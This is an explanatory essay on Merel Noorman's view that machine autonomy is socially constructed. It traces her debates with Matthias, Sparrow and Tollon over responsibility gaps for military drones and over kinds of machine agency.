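# Merel Noorman's view that machine autonomy is socially constructed

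## What "autonomy" means for machines, and Noorman's first argument, 2008–2009

Machine autonomy is, roughly, a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing it. Engineers apply the term to drones, driverless cars and programs that act on a user's behalf. Merel Noorman, a Dutch researcher, has argued since 2008 that treating autonomy as a property a machine has more or less of, like memory, leaves out too much. In her field's terms, she holds that machine autonomy is socially constructed: the meaning of "autonomous" depends on the context in which people use it, and people settle, through design, organisation and negotiation, what a machine does unaided and who is responsible for what it does.

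That field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people, institutions and practices shape science and technology, and are shaped by them. Noorman studied it alongside artificial intelligence in Amsterdam and Edinburgh, according to her Tilburg University profile, and received her doctorate from Maastricht University in January 2009. She later became an assistant professor at Tilburg's law school, and then associate professor of Responsible AI in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' profile *Merel Noorman* describes the democratisation of AI as a central theme of her work.

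Much of the interest in the question comes from worries about blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as computers grow more complex and people lose direct control over what they do, it becomes less reasonable to hold anyone responsible for the results. He called this a responsibility gap. Noorman discusses it in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023). If autonomy depends partly on choices, and is not just a property that machines acquire as engineering improves, the gap may be something people are answerable for rather than something that simply happens to them.

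### Two senses of the word

In the engineering sense, autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out complex tasks for some time without direct human control, usually in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. In the moral sense, it is a person's capacity to act on their own reasons and motives. Philosophers often treat this capacity as a condition of moral responsibility. On the usual account, blaming someone for a harm requires showing that they helped to cause it, could have known it might follow, and acted freely, so we excuse people who were coerced.

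Something can be autonomous in either sense without being autonomous in the other. A robot that inspects a pipeline unsupervised for a month has considerable engineering autonomy, but we need not assume that it has motives. A patient who depends on nurses for every movement has almost no engineering autonomy, but may still be capable of refusing treatment for her own reasons.

*Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* traces the split to the history of robotics, where autonomy came to mean performing tasks independently, while philosophers continued to ask about the capacity to choose one's own goals. The paper also raises the question of what makes a goal the system's own. Its proposed answer is that the system must have a body and continually work to keep it stable. Even if that answer is wrong, the question is a problem for anyone who hopes to get from the engineering sense of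 autonomy to the moral one just by adding capability.

The moral sense of autonomy provides no clear test even for people. Noorman points out in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that philosophers have reached little consensus on which human capacities make free action possible, and that in practice we attribute autonomy by degrees. We consider adults more autonomous than children, and we think addiction or peer pressure reduces a person's autonomy.

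### A formula with three places

Computer scientists who worked on software agents (programs that act with some independence) noticed early that the word "autonomous" is incomplete on its own. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, called autonomy a relational concept and distinguished between an agent's independence from its environment and its independence from other agents. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2003), in *From Automaticity to Autonomy*, expressed the relation as "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y", where x is the agent, μ is the goal or matter, and y is the other party x might depend on.

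When an operator gives a delivery drone the coordinates of a destination, the drone works out how to get there. The drone is autonomous with respect to the operator about the route, because it picks the path, but not about the destination, because the operator picks that. So the question "is this drone autonomous?" can't be answered until someone specifies about what and with respect to whom. Castelfranchi calls the drone's freedom over means executive autonomy, and distinguishes it from motivational autonomy, which is freedom over goals.

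The third place matters too. A drone that finds its position by satellite depends for that on whoever runs the satellites, but not on its operator. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, add that belonging to an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can also supply powers and resources that increase it. A drone that must obey a traffic-control service has fewer routes to choose from, but the service's data on other aircraft might let it fly through places where it would otherwise have to hand control back.

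This is not quite Noorman's view yet. Once someone has filled in the three places, anyone can answer the remaining factual question by watching the drone and the operator. A relation need not be a social construction. Oslo is north of Paris, for example, and no negotiation will change that. The formula leaves open how the places came to be filled as they are. STS scholars ask questions of this sort, such as why the operator keeps the choice of destination and gives up the choice of route, when the manufacturer could sell the same airframe with software that picks destinations from a list.

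### What STS scholars mean by social construction

Calling something socially constructed here means that its meaning or form depends on human choices and agreements that could have gone otherwise, not that it is unreal. Deborah G. Johnson, a philosopher of technology who later wrote with Noorman on military robots, explains the idea in *Social Construction of Technology* by contrasting it with technological determinism. Determinists hold that technology develops by a logic of its own, apart from society, and that once people adopt a technology it changes their society. Constructivists reject the first claim outright. They accept a good part of the second, but insist that society also shapes technology. Johnson reports that they disagree about whether nature has a fixed character, and that many of them set the question aside. Constructivists need not believe that agreement alone can make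 a technology work.

STS scholars use the term interpretive flexibility for the openness of one artefact to different readings, and their stock example is the bicycle. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) looked at the nineteenth-century high-wheeler, which had a huge front wheel. Some riders saw it as a fast and manly machine. Enlarging the wheel was the only way to go faster at a fixed rate of turning, so makers built bigger ones, and the Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had a front wheel of 56 inches. Many women and elderly men saw the same bicycle as dangerous, because hitting a stone could throw the rider over the handlebars. Designers who worked on that problem lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back, and one result was Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879.

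This flexibility ends when the arguments close, sometimes because the parties redefine the problem, and sometimes because a supposedly decisive proof persuades outsiders more than it persuades specialists. The design then stabilises, to a greater or lesser degree. Pinch and Bijker borrow a way of tracking this from Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who observed scientists dropping qualifications from their statements. Scientists first write that experiments "claim to show" that X exists, then that the experiments show it, and finally just that X exists. By then X has become what STS scholars call a black box, something whose inner workings and history people no longer examine because they take it for granted. The word "autonomous" could easily go the same way. "The engineers let this drone choose its route" becomes "this drone is autonomous", which no longer mentions the engineers. Noorman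 and Johnson later made this point about military robots.

Pinch and Bijker's 1984 paper discusses an objection that bears on Noorman's whole argument. The sociologist Michael Mulkay had remarked that it is fairly easy to show that the social meaning of television varies with context, but much harder to show that what counts as a *working* television set varies too. Pinch and Bijker reply that the rival meanings of the high-wheeled bicycle led to different bicycle designs. A constructivist about autonomy similarly needs to show that different understandings of autonomy lead to different machines, not just that people talk about autonomous machines in different ways.

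### "Limits to the Autonomy of Agents"

Noorman first published the argument in "Limits to the Autonomy of Agents", a paper she presented at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Twente in June 2007. It appeared in 2008 in *Current Issues in Computing and Philosophy*, a collection of eighteen papers selected from more than eighty.

Noorman disputes the suggestion, made by writers on computing, that artificial agents would become increasingly close to humans in their autonomy. That suggestion had revived a debate about whether computers could or should count as autonomous moral agents. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that a program can be morally accountable for what it does, though not responsible, if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive enough when described at a suitable level. John Sullins argued in 2006 that a robot would be a full moral agent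 if it could do a nurse's job and understood the nurse's duties. By autonomy Sullins meant only that no other agent directly controls the robot, a definition Noorman later described as narrow by the standards of moral philosophy.

Noorman begins by proposing that autonomy is a context-dependent notion that people use as an instrument for understanding, describing and organising the world. Using the notion to organise can have practical consequences beyond description. For example, a manager who draws up the rota on the assumption that a drone is autonomous has decided that nobody will be watching it.

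She then analyses two conceptions of autonomy, probably the engineering and the moral sense, since she contrasts those two in the encyclopedia entry a few years later. She uses the comparison to argue the claim in her title, that the limits to the autonomy of artificial agents are multiple and flexible, and depend on the conceptual frameworks and social contexts that give the word its meaning. An engineer might put the limit at the point where the machine needs rescuing, while a moral philosopher might put it where the machine's goals stop being its own, which could be at the very start. If so, there is no single scale of autonomy with machines near the bottom and humans at the top.

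Noorman therefore concludes that better technology will not inevitably make humans and machines equals in autonomy. If people do come to treat them as equals, that will be the result of normative choices, or choices about how things ought to be.

The negative half of the argument looks sound to the extent that the two senses of autonomy are distinct. If a machine can gain engineering autonomy without gaining motives, then progress in engineering autonomy does not by itself give machines autonomy in the second sense. Anyone who predicts that machines will become as autonomous as humans should therefore say which sense they mean.

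The positive half is harder. Suppose a machine met whatever conditions the moral sense imposes. Daniel Dennett thought it possible to hold a computer responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, and James Moor regarded it as an empirical question whether machines could make and justify ethical judgements. On this view, classing such a machine with humans would mean recognising a fact about it. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, by contrast, hold that a robot cannot be a moral agent because its capacities come from engineering and programming. If they are right, at least one limit is fixed.

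Noorman could reply by drawing on her own remarks about humans. Philosophers do not agree on which capacities make a person autonomous, so somebody has to decide which facts count before the facts can settle the matter. That seems fair for as long as the disagreement lasts. It does not make every decision equally good, and her conclusion does not require that, since a normative choice can be a bad one. Joanna Bryson took a similar position in 2018. She defines a moral agent as whatever a society deems responsible for its actions, and adds that people also choose which capacities to build into machines. Once a machine has been built, only the choice about how to treat it remains.

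Noorman also goes a step beyond much of the STS work she draws on by using the word "normative". Johnson notes that constructivists, who were mostly historians and social scientists, tended to see their job as description and generally denied that their perspective was ethical. But if the standing of machines results from a choice, one can ask who made it and whether they chose well.

### *Mind the gap*

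Noorman's doctoral thesis, *Mind the gap: a critique of human/technology analogies in artificial agents discourse* (2009), followed within months. It criticizes how people who write about artificial agents often describe technology by analogy with human beings.

Noorman later cites the thesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for the engineering sense of autonomy, which she distinguishes from the moral sense. She cites it again when discussing Johnson's objection to Floridi and Sanders. Johnson had argued in 2006 that treating computers as independent moral agents draws attention away from the people who design, deploy and use them. Noorman writes, citing the thesis, that doing so also postpones the question of who must answer for the circumstances in which people let such agents run.

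The question poses some difficulty for Floridi and Sanders, who recommend that people deal with a badly behaved artificial agent directly, by modifying or deleting it. That may be right, but someone decided to let the program run where it could do harm, with whatever access it had, and we can't learn whether that decision was reasonable by deleting the program.

### Three claims under one label

"Machine autonomy is socially constructed" can mean at least three things. This division is the report's, not Noorman's. It is useful because the three claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the next.

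1. What the word "autonomous" means depends on context.
2. What a machine does unaided depends on human arrangements.
3. Who answers for what the machine does is something people negotiate.

The first claim is true, but by itself it doesn't show that machine autonomy is socially constructed. "Tall" means one thing among jockeys and another among basketball players, but that doesn't mean society constructs anyone's height. Mulkay's point about television is the same.

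The second claim is about machines as well as words. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how large public agencies had automated decisions on fines, loans and benefits, so that discretion passed from the official at the desk to the managers and computer experts who turn rules into algorithms. An automated system issues a speeding fine unaided because people set it up to do so. If an officer reviewed each case again, the same camera would do less by itself. But no reorganisation will get a camera to read a number plate that its lens cannot resolve, so the claim has to be that human arrangements only partly determine a machine's autonomy.

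Noorman's encyclopedia entry gives a good example of the third claim, taken from Batya Friedman. A programmer released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and it spread far faster than he had expected. Worms were new at the time, and Friedman asked whether he had really been negligent. Today nobody would excuse the same act, because expectations about what a programmer should foresee have changed. One might object that this shows only a change in whom people *hold* responsible, and that a whole profession could be wrong about who *is* responsible. The third claim is much more controversial if it covers both.

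In the 2008 paper, Noorman makes the first claim outright. She leans towards the second when she says that people use the concept of autonomy to organise the world and that its limits vary with social context. But she is describing the limits of a concept, and would need an example like the bicycle makers' workshops to show the same of the machines. The third claim appears in the early work only as the thesis's question about who must account for the conditions in which agents operate. Noorman stated it fully in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), where she argued that human responsibility for robotic systems results from continuing negotiations among the people involved.

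## How the autonomy of military robots is defined and made, 2013–2014

Noorman turned to military robots in several papers from 2013 and 2014, most of them written with Johnson. The papers respond to Andreas Matthias and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued some years earlier that once a machine is autonomous enough, there may be no human whom we can fairly hold responsible for what it does.

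### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias takes the usual conditions for blaming someone, knowledge and free choice, to mean that she must have had control over what happened. The operator of an ordinary machine has control because the operating manual describes what the machine will do. She is therefore responsible for any damage it does while working as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it departs from the specification.

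Machines that learn while in use do not fit this arrangement, because nobody can write a manual that predicts what they will do. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own parameters after installation. The lift also has no defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and whoever builds it must permit them. Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise such machines, which may be too fast, have better information than the supervisor, or cost too much to watch. He also thinks society will not give them up. If Matthias is right, nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be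 responsible for them.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the worry to war and adds the premise that a war is just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and in any case an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but not autonomous enough to be held responsible for what they do. He concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. *Just War and Robots' Killings*, a later reply,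 calls this the responsibility trilemma and treats it as the most important argument against killer robots.

Sparrow exempts the weapons of his own day from his argument. He compares a cruise missile that steers itself to a long-range artillery shell, and says an officer who fires one accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place. His argument concerns machines that choose their own targets in some stronger sense, which he does not fully explain. He says the nature of free will is too large a topic for his paper.

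### From metaphor to black box

In their main reply, "Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots" (2014), Noorman and Johnson argue that people who write about these robots use "autonomy" metaphorically, and so often treat a robot's autonomy as a black box. Because we already use the word "autonomous" for people, we think we know what it means, and may not ask what the robot does by itself or in what conditions. When we also overlook its engineers, the robot looks like another agent on the battlefield, and it becomes natural to ask whether we should blame it or the officer who sent it.

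Even a word that doesn't mention autonomy can have this effect. According to the Mitchell Institute (2017), an aerospace think tank, the US Air Force adopted the term "remotely piloted aircraft" because people had misread "unmanned" to mean that the aircraft, which pilots flew from elsewhere, were totally autonomous. Filler (2026) complains in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that speculative fears of runaway machines still distract people from more immediate dangers of military AI.

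Noorman and Johnson exempt Matthias, one of the two people who made the argument, from their diagnosis because he specifies several kinds of programming that count as autonomous. This is a large exception, because his argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict a learning machine, which could be true whatever we call the machine.

The diagnosis fits Sparrow better, though he too separates weapons that act without immediate human control from machines that are autonomous in a more robust sense. He then says that autonomy and moral responsibility go together, so when an agent acts autonomously, we can't hold anyone else responsible. This is plausible for the moral sense of autonomy, but a weapon that is very good at finding tanks is autonomous only in the engineering sense, and its skill gives us no reason to excuse the people who sent it. Sparrow's argument then depends on his comparison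 with child soldiers, which is convincing only to the extent that a targeting program has ends of its own, as a child does.

### What engineers and officials mean by the word

Examining how robot autonomy is constructed means looking at what the people who build and buy robots call autonomous. In recommendations published in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, Johnson and Noorman (2014) distinguish three ways computer scientists use the term, and refer readers to "Negotiating autonomy" for a fuller discussion.

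- Some use "autonomy" for high-level automation. An autopilot that also handles take-off and landing is more autonomous, on this usage, than one that only holds a course.
- Others mean that a machine finds its way around by relying on a model of its surroundings, as a drone does when it plans a path across a stored map.
- Others mean only that a machine responds to its environment. Sensors provide input, and the machine reacts as its programmers arranged.

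None of these implies that the machine has motives or that its designers have lost control of it. People called drones autonomous because they had recently become able to take off from and land on an aircraft carrier unaided. Johnson and Noorman point out that this is far from independently choosing targets in combat. Even a drone called autonomous may still need an operator to watch it and step in when conditions are irregular.

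*Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (Johnson and Noorman, 2014), an article for a military readership, separately discusses "autonomy as high-end automation". It observes that at first glance people may seem not to be responsible for what an autonomous robot does. That impression weakens once we place the robot on a scale with other automated equipment. Nobody thinks an airline stops being responsible for its landings when it installs an automatic landing system, and it is hard to see at what higher level of automation that responsibility would end.

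Engineers have often divided that scale into levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, whom Noorman and Johnson cite, proposed such a scale for undersea vehicles in 1978, with the human doing the whole job at one end and the computer doing it at the other. By 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which gives the Pentagon independent advice, wanted to get rid of the levels. "Negotiating autonomy" quotes the definition in the task force's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which describes autonomy as the ability to carry out a particular action automatically, or in a "self-governing" way inside "programmed boundaries".

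This definition supports Noorman and Johnson's view in two ways. It applies autonomy to actions rather than whole vehicles, so a drone can be autonomous in holding its altitude but not in releasing a weapon. It also mentions boundaries, which somebody has to program. The task force went further and advised against viewing autonomy as an intrinsic property of a vehicle in isolation. It wrote that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level, and that the software embodies the limits on what they have delegated. In slides about the study, the Defense Science Board listed the idea that autonomy is a "black box" among the common misperceptions.

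The task force's account also makes the claim that designers "make" autonomy concrete. Designers allocate each cognitive function, such as planning a route or noticing a fault, to the computer or the operator, often implicitly and without examining what this will mean for users. The right allocation can change between phases of a mission, and between the operator, the team leader and the mission commander. A system can therefore be at several levels of autonomy at once, which was the objection to using levels. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues used the report as an occasion to discuss misconceptions of this kind in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, so the complaint was not limited to STS scholars.

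Still, the board had a stake in the matter. The Pentagon had asked the task force to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively, and the task force thought that alarming images of computers taking uncontrolled action were limiting its adoption. A 2010 Air Force report, which Noorman and Johnson also quote, expected "far greater use of autonomous systems" to increase capability and save staff and money. The political theorist Heather Roff, in HuffPost's *The DoD's New Moral Code*, accused the department of shifting the terms of the debate because the public was uncomfortable with its goals. If people construct the meaning of "autonomous", they also constructed the reassuring meaning, which suits an organisation that wants to buy more drones. That doesn't make the definition wrong, but it means we can't treat it as simply what remains when the metaphors are removed.

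Noorman and Johnson analyze documents and concepts. This method can show that engineers and officials use one word for several things, that an argument shifts from one meaning to another, and that official bodies describe autonomy as something designers allocate. It is less suited to showing how a particular team of engineers decided what to leave to the computer, or whether a different idea of autonomy would have led that team to build a different drone. To find that out, someone would have to watch the team at work or go through its records.

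### Renegotiating responsibility for drones

If designers and commanders decide what a robot does unaided, how does anyone become responsible for those decisions? Noorman takes up this question in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, which appeared online in October 2013. Responsibility practices are the established ways in which people assign duties, expect others to meet them and hold one another to account. Some are formal, like the military codes that oblige soldiers to follow orders and that military courts have refined over time. Newcomers learn others from colleagues. Together, these practices determine what counts as a failure and who has to explain it.

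New technology can unsettle such practices. Noorman's example is the arrival of drones in the US armed forces. Flying a drone took skills that pilots did not yet have, commanders needed different strategies, and the forces began to make decisions in new ways, so people had to work out again who was responsible for what. Noorman says they negotiated both what the technology should do and mean and how to interpret and assign responsibility. These negotiations extended beyond the armed forces, and Johnson and Noorman mention the growing public argument about the ethics of drone warfare as a sign that the United States was still developing its norms, policies and laws.

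A dispute from 2008, which is not Noorman's example, shows what such a negotiation can be like. The Air Force required pilots of its larger drones to be rated officers, who are formally qualified as aircrew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rethinking UAV Operations* reported that General Norton Schwartz, the nominee for chief of staff, told senators he would decide quickly whether to keep the rule, and that a blend of rated and non-rated operators might make the most sense. Later that year, according to the magazine's *Rated to Fly*, a personnel official announced a new training programme whose graduates would be qualified to fly drones, even in civil airspace, but would not be rated pilots in the traditional sense. The Army, meanwhile, trained enlisted soldiers to operate its drones.

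The aircraft itself did not settle this question, but the answer affects responsibility because we judge people partly by what their training should have taught them. If an operator misreads a warning that every rated pilot would have understood, we might blame the operator in one service and the course designers in the other.

### One drone, three arrangements

An imaginary armed drone has software that never changes. It can fly a route, recognise military trucks, and fire at them if its settings permit. Its operators decide where and for how long it may fly, and whether a person has to approve each shot. In this example, the drone mistakes a bus for a truck.

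| Arrangement | What the drone does without a person | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| One operator watches one drone and approves every shot. | It flies the route and proposes targets. | The operator who approved the shot, and the commander who set the rules for approval |
| One operator watches six drones and has ten seconds to stop each shot. | It also fires, unless someone intervenes in time. | Whoever decided on six drones and ten seconds |
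| There is no radio link. A commander has set an area and a two-hour limit. | It does everything between launch and return. | The commander who chose the area, and the officer who reported that it held no civilians |

The drone acts more independently in each row than in the one before, without any change to its code. Responsibility also moves, mostly upwards and to earlier decisions. In the second arrangement, it would be unfair to put most of the blame on an operator who missed one of six warnings. The Defense Science Board's slides list "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of unmanned systems. This would be an example, because the operator has the duty to prevent bad shots but little power to do so.

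The chain of command can't change the software's capacity to act alone or its tendency to mistake buses for trucks, but people decide how much of that capacity it may use. An engineer could therefore object that the drone's autonomy was the same throughout and that only its permissions changed. But to judge who is responsible for the bus, we need to know what the drone was free to do that day, and that depended partly on the commander's arrangements. This supports the second of the three claims in the previous section, that what a machine does unaided depends on human arrangements, if "depends" is read as "depends partly".

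### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

The mistake in the table is an easy case because everyone could have expected it. A harder case would be one where, in the third arrangement, enemy soldiers surrender and sit down beside their trucks, and the drone destroys the trucks and kills the soldiers. The drone stayed within its area and two-hour limit and fired at real military trucks, but nobody had set a boundary for surrender because nobody had thought of it. This is close to Sparrow's original case, and pointing to the people who set the other boundaries doesn't obviously answer it.

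Johnson and Noorman reply that if a responsibility gap ever arises, the cause will be human decisions to deploy machines "without knowing how they will behave", not the complexity of the technology. People will understand the machines at some level even when they can't fully predict them. People have to decide whether a machine is reliable and safe enough for its task, and they can answer for that decision. In our case, someone judged that the drone was fit to operate for two hours with no radio link.

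Matthias anticipated this argument. In a footnote he grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". In another he dismisses statistics about reliability, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. He is right that being responsible for using a risky machine differs from being responsible for a particular thing it does, but it is not clear that we need the second kind of responsibility to blame someone. We judge an artillery officer by whether she had good enough reason to fire, given what she knew about how shells scatter, without requiring her to foresee where each one will land.

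Sparrow accepts this for artillery but denies that it applies to weapons that choose their own targets, because the orders given to an autonomous machine don't determine what it does. That would be a serious difference if the machine had ends of its own. For a drone that is autonomous only in the engineering sense, the difference seems to be only that nobody could predict what the drone would do, and as we have just seen, officers can be responsible for taking unpredictable risks.

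The reply does not close the responsibility gap completely. If the tests were thorough, the commander had excellent reasons, and the drone still killed the surrendering soldiers, perhaps nobody is to blame. Johnson and Noorman have narrowed the gap from everything an autonomous machine does to the harms that remain when everyone has been careful. We already live with some such harms. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely driven vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, and says that society bears the cost in such cases. Sparrow also allows for accidents, but objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find someone responsible.

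Much therefore depends on how often careful people will be taken by surprise. The record up to 2012 is little help in judging this, because the deployments were not very careful. The Defense Science Board found that troops often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat, and used many of them in ways the developers had not anticipated. Under the pressure of war, systems had gone into the field without passing through the formal test process. People who skip the tests can't claim afterwards that the result was unforeseeable. But the Board's task force also listed machine learning among the technologies that still needed research, so we can learn little from its findings about the machines that worried Matthias, which keep learning after they leave the factory.

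A further problem is that showing people have settled who is responsible doesn't show that the settlement is fair. Noorman claimed in 2013 that negotiations determine whether people are, and will be *considered* to be, responsible. In a popular piece summarised in Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check*, Johnson expects liability, insurance and public criticism to make sure that humans take responsibility for their robots. Both may well be right, and Sparrow could agree with them, but he worries that the armed forces will settle on holding the commanding officer responsible, and that this will be unjust.

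Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that AI creates gaps in accountability (who must explain what happened) and active responsibility (the duties people take on beforehand), but not in culpability, or blame. Responsibility practices are well suited to filling both gaps. For example, an armed service can decide before launching a drone who will monitor it, who will investigate if it kills the wrong people, and who must explain the result to the victims' families.

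Johnson and Noorman recommend doing this early in development, under the principle that responsibility for artificial agents "resides with human beings". They admit that people could release agents for which no human is fairly responsible, so the principle must be a commitment rather than a prediction. Read this way, it brings them closer to Sparrow than the dispute over metaphors suggests. He holds that nobody should deploy such weapons unless someone can answer for what they do, and Johnson and Noorman want to create the conditions in which someone can. They still disagree with him about whether any such conditions would be enough for a weapon that picks its own targets.

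## Kinds of machine agency: the 2014 account, its critics and later evidence

A weapon that picks its own targets is an agent of some kind, and the dispute with Sparrow depends a good deal on which kind. Johnson and Noorman addressed the general question in "Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency" (2014), their chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. Several philosophers had proposed that artefacts could literally be moral agents. Johnson and Noorman replied that people use "agency" in at least three senses, and that confusing them causes problems.

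### Causing, acting for and choosing

The most modest meaning of agency is causal efficacy. An artefact has it if it makes a difference to what happens, as a refrigerator's thermostat does by keeping the milk cold. Johnson and Noorman show that this leaves out a lot, using Johnson's refrigerator as an example. The refrigerator stops maintaining its temperature if Johnson doesn't pay the electricity bill or the power company's staff don't turn up for work, although it seems to run by itself. We could count the power grid as part of the system, or even the lorries that bring chilled food to the shops. We have agreed to call only the box in the kitchen a refrigerator, which is convenient when buying or moving one.

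An artefact can also act for someone, much as a lawyer acts for a client. An autopilot, for example, does work that human pilots used to do. Most autopilots take control only when a pilot flips a switch, though designers could let them take over on a signal from another part of the aircraft. The philosopher Fabio Tollon adds the example of share trading in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* (2019). Investors used to telephone a stockbroker, but now a program finds the buyer within limits the investor has set.

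Autonomous agents can think, decide and intend, and act accordingly. The standard example is an adult human, such as someone who weighs two job offers and takes the worse-paid one because she prefers the work.

Only this last kind causes serious disagreement. Calling the thermostat a cause, or the autopilot a stand-in for the pilot, doesn't settle whether we can blame either. But autonomy brings a moral status. We let people vote once we think they are old enough to make their own political decisions, and we blame them for what they freely choose to do. Johnson and Noorman object to arguments that give machines this status by analogy, because such arguments switch from the engineering sense of autonomy to the moral one.

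Some philosophers would deny that causing something, or acting on someone's behalf, can count as *moral* agency. Kroes and Verbeek note in their introduction that traditional ethical theories treat calling a speed bump morally good as a category mistake. Everyone agrees that speed bumps slow cars down, so this dispute is mostly about terminology. Johnson and Noorman show that one popular analogy is bad, but that doesn't settle whether a machine could ever choose freely, which depends on what the machine is like.

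### Advice to developers and others

Their *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, from the same year, advises developers to make claims about autonomy sparingly and to say exactly what they mean. For example, a car that parks itself and a car with no driver are both called "autonomous", but they need different laws. Johnson and Noorman note that developers may have an incentive to exaggerate, and also address their advice to journalists, financiers and policymakers.

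They also ask developers to treat an artificial agent as a sociotechnical system, meaning the people, machines, rules and organisations that carry out a task together. For example, if a robot finds its own way around a hospital to deliver remote care, its engineers have to test it, the hospital has to train the people who run it, and the buyer has to check that it won't interfere with the hospital's other procedures. Developers who think only about the robot are likely to forget some of these people.

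The timing matters because early design decisions can rule out later ways of assigning responsibility. Google's road trials set off a debate about liability in California and Nevada, but by then the company had already made many decisions about how the car should behave. Developers can include a recorder early in the design so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. The recommendations are sensible but not binding. A company that sells more cars by calling them autonomous has little incentive to follow the recommendation about wording unless a regulator or a court creates one.

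### Should we drop the word?

Tollon accepts causal efficacy and "acting for" as kinds of machine agency, but he objects to keeping "autonomy" as the name of a third kind. He raises a separate objection to each sense of the word.

Tollon borrows an argument from Richard Alterman against the engineering sense of "autonomous". Developers get a system ready, run it, find a bug, and go back to getting it ready. Whatever intelligence the system shows comes from both preparing and running it, so it is arbitrary to call it autonomous in only one of those stages. Tollon concludes that "autonomous" doesn't refer to anything in discussions of design, and that Johnson therefore needn't worry about people confusing its two senses.

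This seems too quick. A drone that flies for two hours with no radio link is flying without human control, even if engineers spent the previous month repairing it. Their work matters when we ask who deserves credit or blame for the flight, as Johnson and Noorman would agree. And a word can cause confusion without referring to anything, as "phlogiston" did.

Tollon's complaint about the moral sense of autonomy is better. Johnson wrote in 2006 that there is something mysterious and non-deterministic about human decisions, and that this makes us free and responsible. Tollon points out that this presupposes libertarianism about free will, the view that free action is incompatible with determinism and that we nevertheless act freely, which many philosophers reject. If we had to settle that debate first, we might never find out whether a machine was autonomous. Tollon would rather start from less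 ambitious ideas, such as governing oneself or acting without coercion or manipulation.

He also wants to separate autonomy from responsibility. In his example, a person programs a strike location into a drone, the drone carries out the strike by itself, and it turns out that only civilians were there. The drone acted autonomously, but we would blame the human error.

These objections weaken the joint chapter's contrast between people, who choose freely, and machines, whose options their designers determine. If determinism is true, something determines our options too. But Noorman's own argument doesn't need libertarianism, since she has stressed that philosophers disagree about which capacities free action requires. She and Johnson could also have used the drone example themselves. Tollon mostly extends their worry and proposes a stronger remedy. They want people to say which sense of "autonomous"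 they mean, while he wants to stop using the word in this debate. He differs from them more sharply in a footnote, where he says his intuition is that machines will inevitably come to set their own goals. Noorman had rejected that kind of inevitability in 2008, and would presumably ask who is going to build such machines and why.

### Autonomy as a set of capacities

Many philosophers think that whether something is autonomous depends on what it can do, not on how people talk about it or organise its work. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) develop this view in detail in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, where they place autonomy on a spectrum. A self-driving car is near the bottom. Unlike a remote-controlled car, it can respond to its surroundings without a person steering it. At the top are some mature humans, who set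 their own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and can examine and revise their values.

On this account, current AI ranks near the bottom for agency. Formosa and colleagues argue that it lacks even the basic agency of a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its environment to stay alive. They describe AI systems as static and operating within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". They also compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise.

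The description of AI as rigid fits recent agents poorly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports agents working on jobs such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. When Anthropic's coding agent stops on its own, it most often does so to offer the user a choice between approaches. No programmer wrote out the agents' steps beforehand. An agent that runs a test, reads the result and tries something else is adapting to its environment, even if the underlying model does not change.

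But in these cases the system chose the means, while a user normally supplied the goal. Better performance also doesn't show that a system values anything, or has the living body that Formosa and colleagues think important. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, still states, citing work from 2025, that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. One of the scales it reproduces defines full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control. That definition doesn't involve revising one's values, so the survey's statement resembles the conclusion of Formosa and colleagues in wording but doesn't support it.

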